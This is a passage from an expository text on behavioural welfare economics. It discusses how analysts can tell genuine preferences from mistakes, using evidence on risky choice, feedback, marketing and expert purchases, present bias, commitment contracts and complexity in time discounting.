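Bernheim and colleagues tested confidence ratings and riskless versions on the same decisions. They recruited 999 people online and gave them choices such as $16 for certain or a 50% chance of $30. The certain sum was $1 more than the gamble's average payoff in half of the tasks and $1 less in the rest, so someone who cared only about the average would take the certain sum half the time.

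In the riskless versions, a participant might choose between $16 and an amount written as a formula that came to $15. After each choice, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One group made all their choices before answering questions about what the options contained, so the questions could not have affected their choices.

This group took the certain sum in 76% of the risky tasks and the plainly stated sum in 64% of the riskless tasks. Ordinary caution could explain the first result but not the second, because the riskless tasks had no risk to avoid. When both options became less likely to pay, as in a choice between a 20% chance of $16 and a 10% chance of $30, participants picked the safer option 17 percentage points less often. The corresponding change in the riskless tasks produced a 14-point fall. An analyst who relied on the riskless versions would conclude that people's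 caution was largely a mistake.

Judged by the confidence ratings, however, gambling looked mistaken. Participants rated their confidence below 50 in 11% of their risky choices. They took the certain sum in only 43% of those choices, compared with 78% of the rest.

To find out what low ratings meant, Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 new participants to explain their ratings. People often gave low ratings because the gamble they had chosen might not pay off, or because they liked both options about equally. Neither is a reason to think they chose badly. Someone who knowingly takes a 50% chance of $30 can be sure it was the right choice for her even though she doesn't know whether she will win.

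Another problem was that some participants thought the riskless tasks involved risk. Bernheim and colleagues made the absence of risk more obvious and, separately, counted only the tasks that participants had understood. With either change, caution remained strong in the risky tasks but fell sharply in the riskless ones. This result supports Oprea's critics, although the experiment used choices between two options and did not test the fourfold pattern directly.

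Both measures can still be useful despite these results. An analyst who collects confidence ratings should also ask people why they are unsure. An analyst who uses riskless versions should check that people understand there is no risk, and see how much of the pattern remains among those who do.

### Learning from feedback

Complexity does less harm if people can learn from their mistakes. To do so, they need to make the same kind of choice repeatedly and find out soon afterwards how each one turned out. A child who burns his mouth on hot food gets this kind of feedback, but a worker saving for retirement may not learn for forty years whether she saved enough, and by then she can't start again.

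She could try to learn from older people, but Beshears and colleagues doubt that this helps much. Each generation faces different financial circumstances, and people respond far more to their own experience than to other people's. For example, after Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, workers at other American firms did little to reduce their holdings of their employers' stock.

Experience can even mislead if the bad outcome is rare. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance of going bankrupt each year. After 20 years, about 82% of workers at such firms will never have lived through a bankruptcy (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82). Judging from their own experience, they will conclude that company stock is safe.

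Credit cards give much better feedback, since a customer who pays late soon sees the fee on her statement. Beshears and colleagues report a study by Agarwal, Driscoll, Gabaix and Laibson in which new cardholders paid four times as much in fees as those with at least four years' experience. Each time a customer paid a particular fee, such as a late payment fee, her chance of paying it again the next month fell by a third, for example from 15% to 10%.

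Customers pay much less in late fees as they gain experience, which suggests that most new customers paid them by mistake. A customer who thought an extra week to pay her bill was worth $30 would probably keep paying the $30 fee.

Part of the drop in the following month might have happened anyway, because people often pay late for unusual reasons, such as a holiday or a hospital stay, that are unlikely to recur a month later. One-off events don't explain the gap between new and experienced cardholders as easily, because it persists over years. The researchers also controlled for fixed differences between people, so the gap can't just be due to careless customers closing their accounts.

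### When to trust experienced choices

Beshears and colleagues use the term "asymptotic choice" for relying on what people choose after long experience. For example, they advise giving more weight to the choices of long-serving employees. They draw on the economist Charles Plott, who proposed that people discover their preferences in three stages. In the first, their choices are noisy and full of errors. In the second, their choices are systematic, but they still don't fully understand the situation. In the third, their choices are stable and rational.

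The method works best when the options and their consequences stay much the same, so that lessons from earlier choices still apply. If a bank changes its fees every few months, its customers have to start learning again. People also have to keep making the choice. Someone who hasn't looked at her savings rate for ten years has learned nothing about whether it suits her, even though the rate has been stable.

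As with employees who leave a firm early, the people who drop out can differ from those who stay. Suppose 100 people join a wine club, and 40 of them like the wine. Within a year, 50 of the 60 who don't like it have left. An analyst who looks only at the remaining 50 members will find that 80% like the wine, twice the share among everyone who joined. Those who left had also learned from experience and made an informed choice to leave. The analyst should follow everyone who joined and count leaving as a choice.

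Experience can also change what people want. A person who disliked olives at twenty and loves them at forty may have acquired a taste, in which case her early refusals were not mistakes. Addictive goods are a harder case. Someone who has smoked for twenty years knows what smoking is like, so the method would give her purchases a lot of weight. Yet Beshears and colleagues cite a US survey in which 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year while trying to quit. Years of smoking teach people what it is like, but may also make them less able to act on what they want.

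Some decisions, such as retiring or choosing a pension, come up too rarely for most people to get good at them. An analyst can sometimes split such a decision into parts and check which ones people repeat. A worker who raises her savings rate finds out within a month or two how she copes with less take-home pay, and can lower the rate again if she can't manage. If she keeps the higher rate after trying both, we have fairly good evidence that she can afford it. She still has to forecast whether it will give her enough to retire on.

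## Marketing: who shaped the choice, and for whose benefit?

A person may understand her options and still prefer one mainly because of the company that sells it. In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own, though both had the same active ingredient, dose and directions (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, 2015). In a radio story carried by WJCT (2013), people with branded painkillers at home explained why they had bought them. One man didn't want his wife to think he was cheap. A woman said Bayer reminded her of her grandmother. A lawyer said he would rather pay a couple of dollars more than spend time working out the difference.

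An analyst checking for this warning sign asks whether someone who gains from the choice influenced it, and whether the person would have chosen the same thing without that influence. If the choice would have been the same, the analyst can ignore the marketing. A choice that marketing did change may or may not be a mistake, because advertising can change choices in several ways.

### What an advertisement can change

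Suppose a face cream costs $10. A woman thinks it is worth $8 to her, so she doesn't buy it. Then she sees an advertisement, decides the cream is worth $12, and buys it. There are three possibilities:

- The advertisement informed her. The cream suits dry skin, which she has, so it was worth $12 to her all along. She gains $2 by buying it.
- The advertisement misled her. The cream is still worth only $8 to her, and she loses $2.
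- The advertisement changed how much she enjoys the cream. She likes the associations it now has, and using it gives her $12 worth of pleasure. She gains $2.

The sales data look the same in all three cases, and in each she would not have bought the cream without the advertisement. Evidence that marketing caused a purchase is therefore not enough to show that the purchase was a mistake.

### Cola and index funds

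Some people prefer the taste of Pepsi in blind tests but buy Coke. Beshears and colleagues think this might not be a problem if drinking from a Coke bottle makes them feel good.

In 1993, the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued for counting this kind of pleasure. They treated an advertisement as a good that people consume together with the product and that makes the product worth more to them, as butter does for bread. On this view, the drinker's tastes have not changed and nobody has tricked her. She is buying cola and its associations together, and a blind test measures only what she thinks of the cola.

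An analyst could use this argument to excuse almost any purchase, by supposing that the buyer enjoys the brand. Index funds show why that would go too far. A fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, holds essentially the same shares whoever runs it. Yet Beshears and colleagues report that the fees of such funds differ by a factor of about ten. Suppose two investors each put in $10,000 for 30 years and the shares return 6% a year before fees. The investor who pays a fee of 0.1% a year ends up with about $55,800, while the one who pays 1% ends up with about $43,200.

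Beshears and colleagues doubt that the second investor's choice deserves the same respect as the cola drinker's. People buy index funds to make money, and the expensive fund earns them less from the same shares. Differences in customer service don't explain the range of fees. However, a high fee doesn't prove that the buyer made a mistake. Bronnenberg and colleagues cite a study by Hortaçsu and Syverson, which concluded that some buyers of expensive index funds were paying for real differences, such as how the fund is taxed or how many other funds the same company offers.

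One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the buyer would still have a reason for her choice if she learned the facts. A woman who learns that she prefers Pepsi in blind tests can still enjoy her Coke. An investor who chose the expensive fund because she expected a higher return loses that reason once she learns that both funds hold the same shares. If she still wants the expensive fund because a famous name reassures her, her case is more like the cola drinker's, though she should know that the reassurance costs her $12,600.

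This test can fail when learning the facts reduces the benefit. Painkillers have placebo effects that depend on the brand, so a branded pill may relieve a woman's headache better because she believes in it. If she learns that the cheap pill is identical, she may switch and get less relief. Her original choice would not have been a mistake, even though the new one was better informed.

### An experiment on loan letters

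Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues (2010), in *What's Advertising Content Worth?*, measured how much an advertisement's content affects demand. They worked with a South African lender that mailed loan offers to 53,194 former clients. The median loan was about $150, roughly a third of the median borrower's monthly income, and the most common loan cost about 200% a year in interest.

The lender randomly varied the interest rate, the deadline and eight features of the letter. 8.5% of clients applied before their deadline. Cutting the monthly interest rate by one percentage point raised the application rate by 0.3 percentage points. Showing a photograph of a woman instead of a man raised it by about 0.6 points, as much as cutting the interest rate by a quarter. Showing one example loan instead of four had a similar effect, as did not suggesting a use for the money.

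These effects are large compared with the effect of price, but most applicants would have applied anyway. If a letter with a man's photograph drew 82 applications from 1,000 clients, the same letter with a woman's photograph would draw about 88. If her photograph put nobody off, only about 6 of those 88 people would have applied because of it.

The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. If content had made no difference, results at least this strong would still have occurred 7% of the time for applications and 4% of the time for loans obtained. The effect was statistically significant only for men, though the estimates for women were too imprecise to rule out a large effect. The researchers had trouble predicting which features would work, and several that they expected to matter, such as a comparison with competitors' rates, had no detectable effect.

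Bertrand and colleagues think the content worked mainly by persuasion, meaning that it changed people's decisions without changing what they got from the loan. An advertisement can do this without saying anything false. The clients had all borrowed from this lender before, so the letters probably told them little new. They mostly used such loans for necessities, so a photograph is unlikely to have made the loan more enjoyable. But the experiment could not rule out that the content gave clients new information or made the loan more enjoyable.

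It also doesn't show that the additional loans were mistakes. The letter's content had no significant effect on whether borrowers defaulted. Clients also responded to the substance of the offer. Giving them two more weeks to apply raised applications by about 3 percentage points, five times the effect of the photograph.

### What informed people buy

To find out whether marketing has led people into a mistake, an analyst can look at what well-informed people choose. Beshears and colleagues call the choice of someone with relevant training an "informed preference". They would also consider expert advice, and they give most weight to the choices and advice of people who know the subject well and have no conflict of interest. A pharmacist who buys aspirin for her own headaches meets both conditions, but a financial adviser who earns a commission on the funds he recommends has a conflict of interest,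 even though he knows the subject well.

Financial education has to be substantial. Beshears and colleagues report that simpler fee disclosures barely changed which funds people chose. They also warn that some financial education is little more than marketing, which is one reason to judge it by the quality of people's decisions afterwards.

Bronnenberg and colleagues applied the method to American shoppers who scanned the barcodes of their purchases between 2004 and 2011. They also asked these households for their occupations and the active ingredients of five well-known headache remedies. The average respondent got 59% right, and pharmacists got 89%.

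National brands made up 26% of the headache remedies that the average household bought, but only 9% of those that pharmacists' households bought. Even the 9% may overstate pharmacists' own preference for national brands, because other household members do some of the shopping and stores sometimes run out of their own brand. Among pharmacists who lived alone, the figure was 5%, though there were only 22 of them.

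Part of the gap could come from where pharmacists live and shop. Bronnenberg and colleagues therefore compared people with similar incomes and backgrounds who shopped at the same chain, in the same area and the same quarter of the year. Pharmacists and doctors were still 15 percentage points more likely than people outside health care to buy the store brand. If everyone else would make the same choices if they had the same knowledge, lack of knowledge explains more than half of the average household's branded purchases (15 of the 26 percentage points).

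### Do experts differ only in what they know?

That estimate depends on pharmacists wanting the same things from a painkiller as everyone else. If they simply care less about brands, their purchases don't show what other people would choose if they knew more. Bronnenberg and colleagues tested several ways the assumption could fail.

Pharmacists' above-average incomes can't explain why they buy more store brands, because people with higher incomes tend to buy more national brands. Lawyers, who are also well paid and highly educated, bought fewer store-brand remedies than pharmacists, doctors or nurses. The gap was almost as large among pharmacists and doctors who were not working, so free samples and staff discounts probably explain little of it. Health workers chose similar active ingredients to other shoppers, and were similarly likely to choose tablets over other forms.

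The researchers then looked only at shoppers who could name all five ingredients and firmly believed that store brands were just as safe. Among them, the gap between pharmacists or doctors and people outside health care fell from 15 percentage points to 3, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that knowledge explains most of the gap. But whether store brands are just as safe is debatable, so believing that they are is not simply a matter of knowledge. In 2006, for example, a manufacturer recalled store-brand painkillers because some pills could contain metal fragments.

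If pharmacists were just thriftier, we would expect them to buy more store-brand salt and sugar too, but they didn't. Chefs were 12 percentage points more likely than similar shoppers to buy store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda, as the method would predict, but they were also 11 points more likely to buy store-brand headache remedies. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that chefs may apply some of their knowledge of food to medicine. Chefs may instead care less about brands in general, which would make their salt purchases weaker evidence of what other people would buy if they knew more.

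Even if the assumption holds on average, it may not hold for a particular buyer. The lawyer in the radio story might switch to the store brand if he knew what a pharmacist knows, but the woman who thinks of her grandmother might not, and she would have no reason to switch.

The researchers estimate that if all shoppers knew as much as a pharmacist or doctor, and prices stayed the same, consumers would gain about 4% of what they spend on headache remedies, or roughly $115 million a year. Their model leaves out any placebo benefit shoppers would lose. Knowledge made little difference in most food and drink categories. Across 241 of them, being a chef made someone only about 2% less likely to buy the national brand. When experts also buy the national brand, an analyst has much less reason to call other people's purchases of it mistakes.

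### Paying people to inform themselves

Nobody is an expert on a brand-new product. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) asks whether payments could instead lead ordinary people to inform themselves before they answer.

In a standard method, each participant states the most she would pay for a product. The experimenter then draws a price at random, and she buys at that price if it is no higher than her stated maximum. Her answer affects whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best by answering honestly, though she may still be uninformed about the product.

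Suppose half of all people would value a new app at $90 once they knew it well, and the other half would find it worthless, so its true average value is $45. Finding out for certain takes more effort than the app could be worth, so people rely on a free review. The review is equally likely to praise the app to everyone or to tell each reader correctly whether it would suit her. Readers can't tell which kind they have.

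A reader who sees praise has a two-in-three chance of liking the app, so she offers $60. If the review praised the app to everyone, the average offer is $60. If the review was accurate, half of the participants offer $60 and half offer $0, for an average of $30. Both averages are wrong, and a larger sample won't help, because everyone relied on the same review.

Camara and colleagues propose adding a bet in which each participant, before stating her own figure, predicts the average of the others' figures and earns a bonus if she is close. Someone who reads a review praising the app, then tries it and dislikes it, now knows that the review praised it to everyone, so she can expect the others to give high figures. Learning her own value has improved her prediction, and a large enough bonus makes the effort worthwhile. People therefore have a reason to keep learning until their remaining errors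 are unrelated to one another, and such errors cancel out in a large sample.

The proposal is theoretical, and its guarantees are limited. If participants settle into a favourable pattern of behaviour, the estimated average approaches what fully informed people would say. If they don't, the estimate is at least as good as the best guess based on their initial beliefs. The method can estimate the average value of a product, but Camara and colleagues prove that no method can offer the same guarantees for the number of people who would buy at a given price. They also put no limit on the size of the bonuses or the sample.

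They assume that everyone can discover her own value with some effort, which is plausible for an app but not for a pension that starts in forty years. They also assume that participants reason correctly from what they have read. If an advertisement had convinced all the participants that the app was worth $70, they could predict an average of $70 without trying it, and the bonus would give them no reason to find out its actual value.

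### Which influences are legitimate?

An analyst can usually observe whether a product was marketed, but marketing precedes so many sound purchases that it alone is very weak evidence of a mistake. It is more useful to ask whether the seller encouraged a false belief, or whether well-informed people also buy the product.

An analyst who knows who shaped a choice, and for whose benefit, must still judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. An employer may persuade its workers to buy company stock, or to join a retirement plan in which it matches their contributions. The employer may gain either way, since a good plan helps it keep staff. Most people would object only to persuading them to buy the stock, because they think the stock is bad for the workers and the plan is good for them. But an analyst who decides on that basis is already assuming what is in the workers' interests, which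 she hoped to learn from their choices.

She could instead judge the method of persuasion, whether a shop, an employer or an AI system uses it. This avoids the circularity, but people disagree about methods too. Beshears and colleagues mention Tom Sawyer, who tricked his friends into paying him to let them paint his family's fence. If the friends had a good time, someone who cares only about how they felt would accept their choice as evidence of what was good for them, but someone who thinks trickery disqualifies a choice would not.

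The loan letters raise the same problem, because data on applications cannot settle whether it is acceptable for a lender to use an attractive photograph to sell a loan at 200% interest. The analyst can at least estimate demand separately for letters with and without the photograph, and state which estimate she used and why.

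## Choices over time: which moment's choice should count?

A person's choice can change even when nobody is trying to influence her and she understands her options. For example, she might plan on Monday to go to the gym on Friday evening, then stay at home when Friday evening comes. An analyst who wants to infer her preferences from her choices has to decide whether to count Monday's choice or Friday's.

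Some people never go back on their plans but still care less about the future than about the present. Should an analyst judging their welfare also give their future less weight? Beshears and colleagues treat this simpler question separately.

### Steady discounting

Economists usually describe such people with exponential discounting. A benefit t years away gets the weight δ^t, where δ (delta) is no greater than 1. If δ is 0.95, a benefit counts for 95% of its full value when it is one year away, about 90% at two years and about 21% at thirty. Each extra year of waiting reduces the weight by the same 5%, so the person has no reason to change her mind just because time has passed. If she prefers the larger of two rewards when they are ten and eleven years away, she will still prefer it when they are due today and next year.

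According to Beshears and colleagues, households' saving choices imply a discount rate of about 5% a year. Some economists, including Frank Ramsey and Arthur Pigou, have objected to giving well-being less weight merely because it comes later. Beshears and colleagues think the risk of dying first is the only easily defended reason for discounting. In 1996, a 40-year-old American had about a 0.2% chance of dying within the year, which is far too small to explain a 5% rate.

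The rate matters most over long periods. The Stern report of 2006, an influential study of the economics of climate change, used 0.1% a year, to allow for the possibility that humanity dies out. At that rate, a benefit 100 years away counts for about 90% of its full value, compared with less than 1% at a rate of 5%.

The Stern report weighed people alive now against people not yet born, who have no say, whereas a woman who discounts her own old age is trading one part of her life for another. If she understands what she is giving up, Bernheim's premise that each of us is the best judge of our own well-being favours respecting her choice. An analyst could consistently accept a 5% discount rate for her pension and reject it for climate policy.

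### A plan that reverses itself

Steady discounting can't explain why the woman stayed at home on Friday. For that, economists often use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which adds a second number, β (beta), between 0 and 1. Everything that happens later than now is multiplied by β, on top of the steady discount:

| | Now | 1 period away | 2 periods away | 3 periods away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 1 | δ | δ² | δ³ |
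| Quasi-hyperbolic weights | 1 | βδ | βδ² | βδ³ |
| With β = 1/2 and δ = 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If β is 1, the two models are the same. If β is less than 1, the person has present bias.

Beshears and colleagues work through a case with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. An investment has a cost of 4, and one period later it brings a benefit of 6, both measured in units of well-being. Suppose the investment is an evening at the gym. When she plans it a few days ahead, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so she halves both:

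−(1/2 × 4) + (1/2 × 6) = −2 + 3 = +1

The evening looks worthwhile, and she plans to go. When the evening comes, the cost is immediate and she feels all of it, but she still halves the benefit:

−4 + (1/2 × 6) = −4 + 3 = −1

Now going to the gym looks like a bad idea, and she stays at home. She has learned nothing new about the gym, and neither the effort nor the benefit has changed.

These reversals happen only when the benefit is between 4 and 8. In advance, she will agree to any investment whose benefit is greater than its cost of 4. At the moment of action, she counts only half the benefit, so she will invest only if the full benefit is greater than 8. Outside that range, her plan and her action agree, and the analyst has no conflict to settle.

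She has two revealed preferences between 4 and 8. Each explains what she chose at the time she chose it, so her choices can't show which one represents her interests. The model only describes what she does, although the term "present bias" makes Friday's choice sound like the mistake.

### The case for the earlier plan

Many economists think Monday's choice should count. They judge welfare by the *long-run criterion*, which keeps δ and drops β. By this standard, the evening at the gym is worth −4 + 6 = +2, so staying at home was a mistake.

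One argument for this criterion is that she objects to exercise only when it is about to start. Suppose that on Friday she had to commit either to going every evening for the next 100 evenings, starting that night, or to never going. Going that night is worth −1 to her, but going on each of the other 99 evenings is worth +1, so even on Friday she would choose to go every evening, which is worth 98 more than never going. If she decides one evening at a time, she will never go, which is the outcome she would have rejected.

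People also often say they agree with their plans. Most smokers say they want to quit, for example, and many workers say they should be saving more. Beshears and colleagues accept that people can say such things without acting on them, but they think it would be strange to judge what is good for someone without considering her own view. They also point out that an economist can ask for that view at any time. A diner's order shows what she wants at the table, but someone could also ask her four hours earlier how many courses she plans to eat.

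### The case against it

Bernheim objects that the model also fits a person who thinks too much about the future. Perhaps we are happiest when we live in the moment, and plan badly because we over-intellectualise. If so, Friday's choice is the sound one.

The numbers from the gym example also fit such a case. Suppose the investment is an extra evening at the office. The cost of 4 is time away from her children, and the benefit of 6 is progress in her career. On Monday she agrees to work late on Friday, but on Friday she goes home. Her β is still 1/2, but many people would now say that Friday's choice was better.

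The argument from 100 evenings doesn't settle this. It would also support working late every night, because it relies on how she values 99 of those evenings from a distance, and the dispute is about whether she judges well from a distance.

Bernheim notes that many cultures value living in the moment, and that people on their deathbeds are said to regret working too much. He wonders whether economists who favour the long-run criterion are successful workaholics who think everyone should be more like them. He sides with the plan in cases of substance addiction, because medical evidence gives a separate reason to distrust the choice to use the drug. He doesn't think that reason applies to every broken plan.

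Treating the two moments as two people doesn't settle which choice should count under the test economists often use. That test calls a change an improvement only if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Going to the gym is worth +1 to the woman on Monday and −1 to the woman on Friday, so the test gives no answer. Her choices on Saturday can't break the tie, because the evening is over by then and nothing she chooses can change it or reveal how she values it. Some economists have assumed that people are indifferent to their past consumption. Bernheim calls this arbitrary and probably false, because people do value their past experiences.

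### Estimating behaviour, then deciding what counts

Structural estimation, one of the six methods that Beshears and colleagues review, requires the analyst to state her position on this dispute. She first builds a model of behaviour that includes people's tastes and their possible errors, and estimates its parameters (here β and δ) from data. She then states which of those parameters count towards welfare.

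Suppose we offer the woman many investments that each cost 4 and pay off one period later. In advance, she accepts any with a benefit above 4. At the last minute, she accepts only those with a benefit above 8. She is indifferent in advance when the benefit is 4, so 4 = δ × 4 (β multiplies both sides and cancels out), and δ is 1. She is indifferent at the last minute when the benefit is 8, so 4 = β × δ × 8, and β is 1/2.

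In the second step, an analyst who believes that β reflects a mistake will drop it and value the gym at +2. One who trusts the choice made in the moment will keep β and get −1. Both analysts have the same data and estimates, and collecting more of either wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

The analyst can also accept some of a person's preferences and reject others. For example, Beshears and colleagues describe estimating people's attitudes to risk together with how much they discount the future, then respecting the risk attitudes but allowing discounting only for the risk of death. They like that the method forces researchers to state their assumptions, but warn that it takes considerable resources and can give wrong results if the model of behaviour is wrong.

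Bernheim shows that the second step can be hard even when everyone agrees on the first. In one example, people consider only the options that score high enough on one measure, then choose the one that scores highest on another. Norman thinks the first measure is how much people like an option and the second is how noticeable it is. Norma thinks the reverse. They predict the same choices but disagree about which options make people better off.

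### Snacks and phones

Experiments can show how often people change their minds and in which direction. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam. A week in advance, the employees chose either an apple or a banana, or something less healthy such as a Mars bar or crisps. When the researchers came back, they told everyone that any snack was available and asked them to choose again.

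In advance, 99 of the 200 chose fruit. A week later, about 70 of those 99 switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. If people had changed their minds at random, we would expect similar rates of switching in both directions.

The researchers also varied whether people were likely to be hungry by visiting either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. Some employees made both choices at the same time of day, so they should have been about equally hungry each time. Most of those who had planned to have fruit still switched, so failing to foresee their hunger can't be the main reason. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, because both demand self-control only from their future selves.

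A plan may reflect better judgement than a later choice, or it may be easy to make because the person's future self will have to carry it out. Plans also varied with how people felt when they made them. Among employees who were due to get their snack in the late afternoon, 44% planned to have fruit if they chose just after lunch, but only 22% did if they chose late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungry. An analyst who wanted to respect people's plans would therefore still have to decide which ones should count.

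Stronger evidence would come from people who restrict their own later choices. In a 2020 experiment for *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied how about 2,000 American adults used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants could set a daily time limit for each app. According to the Hamilton Project's brief on the same experiment, *Digital addiction* (2026), they usually couldn't override a limit immediately. They didn't have to set strict limits, but having the option still reduced their use substantially.

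In another part of the experiment, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants continued to use their phones less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Allcott and colleagues use a structural model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

The limits show that many people want to use their phones less and will restrict themselves to do it, which is better evidence than a complaint in a survey. But people set limits in advance, from the same point of view as their plans, so the limits can't show that this point of view is the right one. Calling the 37 minutes a problem assumes that people judge better when they set a limit than when they reach it. It would be more convincing if people renewed a limit after living with it for months, because they would know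 what they were giving up.

### When wanting commitment is a mistake

A person who sets a limit may also have misjudged what it will do for her. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered gym-goers contracts that penalised them for missing a target and paid them nothing extra for reaching it. On paper, such a contract can only make people worse off, so economists often take willingness to sign one as evidence that people know they have a self-control problem. Many of the 1,248 participants signed contracts to exercise more, and they did exercise more as a result.

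But the experimenters also offered contracts to go to the gym *less*, and about half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Someone could reasonably want one or the other, depending on whether they expect to exercise too little or too much, but it is hard to see why the same person would want both.

Carrera and colleagues found two other reasons for doubt. People whose plans and actions conflicted more were hardly any more likely to sign up for the contracts. When the researchers gave participants information that made them more aware of such conflicts, demand fell. If people had been signing up because they understood their self-control problems, we might have expected demand to rise.

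The researchers estimate that offering the contracts made participants worse off overall, even though they exercised more. Suppose, for example, that a woman signs a contract under which she loses $80 if she goes to the gym fewer than 12 times in a month. The contract raises her chance of reaching 12 visits from 40% to 60%, and reaching 12 is worth $100 to her after allowing for the effort. The extra exercise is therefore worth an average of 0.2 × $100 = $20 to her. But she still has a 40% chance of paying the penalty, which costs her an average of 0.4 × $80 = $32, so the contract leaves her $12 worse off on average.

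The choice of penalty can be a mistake too. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment in which low-income savers chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Average savings in the bank rose a lot, but 55% of the clients broke their plan and paid the penalty, which the average alone would not show. They may have broken their plans because the penalties they chose were too small to deter them.

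### Impatience that comes from arithmetic

So far, we have assumed that a low β reflects how people feel about waiting. It may instead reflect how hard it is to work out what a delayed payment is worth. In many experiments where people choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, they tend to look very impatient over short delays and much more patient over long ones. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting can explain this pattern.

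Mistakes can produce the same pattern. Suppose a man's true discount rate is a steady 4% a month. To him, $100 is worth $96 if it arrives in one month and about $3 if it arrives in seven years. He finds these values hard to work out, so his answers fall halfway between them and $50, at $73 and about $27. An economist would conclude that he discounts by 27% a month over the short delay but by less than 2% a month over the long one. He would seem strongly biased towards the present because his answers respond too little to the length of the delay.

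Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this explanation by removing the delay. As in Oprea's experiments with gambles, they gave people "mirrors" of the original problems. Instead of valuing $50 received in 12 months, participants valued $50 reduced by 4% twelve times and paid immediately. That payment was worth 50 × 0.96^12, or about $30.60, so any other answer was a mistake.

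Participants undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued payments that had shrunk many times. The fall in apparent impatience was 86% as steep in the mirrors as in the choices with real delays. Nobody had to wait for anything in the mirrors, yet fitting the quasi-hyperbolic model to them gave a β of 0.85, which economists would normally read as clear evidence of present bias. People who valued a mirror less than others did also tended to value the matching delayed payment less (correlation 0.34).

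Other evidence supported the same conclusion. When the researchers wrote the payments or dates as arithmetic problems to be solved under time pressure, people looked more impatient over short delays. Among choices that people were sure of and made consistently, impatience fell with the length of the delay only a tenth as much as among the other choices. Enke and colleagues conclude that valuation errors cause at least 90% of the pattern.

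That figure relies partly on confidence ratings, which can be hard to interpret, and most of the payments were hypothetical. Confidence had a similar relationship to impatience, though, when the researchers used real food-delivery vouchers. Critics of Oprea's gambling experiments argued that many participants had misunderstood the mirrors, and the same could be true here. But if careless or confused answers can produce a β of 0.85, that too is a reason not to treat a low β as evidence of present bias.

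A better test asks people to choose between a payment today and a larger one in four months, and then between the same payments in four and eight months. Both gaps are four months, so underreacting to the length of the gap shouldn't make the answers differ. Delaying both payments reduced people's apparent annual discount rate by about 3 to 4 percentage points. In the mirrors, the equivalent change raised the rate, so valuation errors don't explain the drop. This suggests that people have some present bias about money, but much less than the usual estimates imply.

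An analyst might recommend a time limit or penalty to help someone who keeps breaking her plans, but neither will help someone who can't work out what a delayed payment is worth. She needs a simpler description of her options, or advice. Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

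Choices over time and complexity are overlapping warning signs. A worker who turns down a larger pension for a smaller lump sum may show both simply because she finds the arithmetic difficult. The experiments by Enke and colleagues were about money and vouchers, so they don't explain why the employees in Amsterdam gave up their fruit. Those employees chose from the same snacks both times, and only the wait had changed. If the worker would make the same choice a year before the payment was due, her plan and her action don't conflict, however impatient she looks. The analyst should then ask whether she understood what each option was worth.

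## How to identify a mistake without assuming what the person prefers

If a mistake is a choice against the person's true preferences, an analyst has to know those preferences to identify mistakes. But an analyst who infers the preferences from choices has to exclude the mistakes first. Because of this circularity, the data can seem to confirm whatever the analyst already believed. Suppose an employee chooses to save 3% of her pay when she fills in a long form and 10% when she fills in a short one. An analyst who believes she really wants to save 10% discards the 3% choice as a mistake, and the remaining choice then fits that belief. Another analyst who starts from 3% discards the 10% choice and finds equally good support, so neither has learned anything from the data about what she wants.

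### Why more choices may not help

Collecting more choices doesn't always settle the matter, even if we can predict perfectly what people will choose. Norman and Norma, the couple in Bernheim's example who agree about behaviour but disagree about welfare, both accept this rule:

Choose the option x with the highest s(x), among those for which u(x) ≥ t.

Here s and u are two scores that each option has, and t is the lowest acceptable u. Suppose t is 4 and a café offers three lunches:

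| Lunch | s | u |
|---|---|---|
| Burger | 7 | 5 |
| Soup | 3 | 9 |
| Curry | 9 | 2 |

The curry fails the threshold, and the burger beats the soup on s, so the customer orders the burger.

Norman takes u to be how much the customer likes each lunch and s to be how noticeable it is, so he concludes that she would have been better off with the soup. Norma takes them the other way round, so she concludes that the customer overlooked the curry and would have been better off with it.

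If the café runs out of burgers, both of them expect her to order the soup. They predict the same order from every possible menu, so no record of her orders could show which of them is right. Their daughter Felicity has a third theory that fits the orders just as well. She thinks the customer has two sets of preferences and struggles to reconcile them.

They could look for evidence other than choices, such as how much customers say they enjoyed their lunch. If enjoyment rose with u but not with s, Norman would have a good case. Bernheim expects it to rise with both, because attractive options also tend to be noticeable.

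Choices can be uninformative even when they are consistent. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describes a man who can share a sum of money equally with a partner or keep it all. Suppose that keeping it all is worth 10 to him but guilt would reduce that by 8, and that sharing is worth 5. He shares, because 5 is more than 2. He would be better off if somebody else gave him all the money, since he would get the 10 without the guilt. But we can't discover this by offering to let somebody else decide in his favour, because he would feel guilty about accepting. He shares every time, so we can't distinguish him by his choices from a man who simply prefers equal shares.

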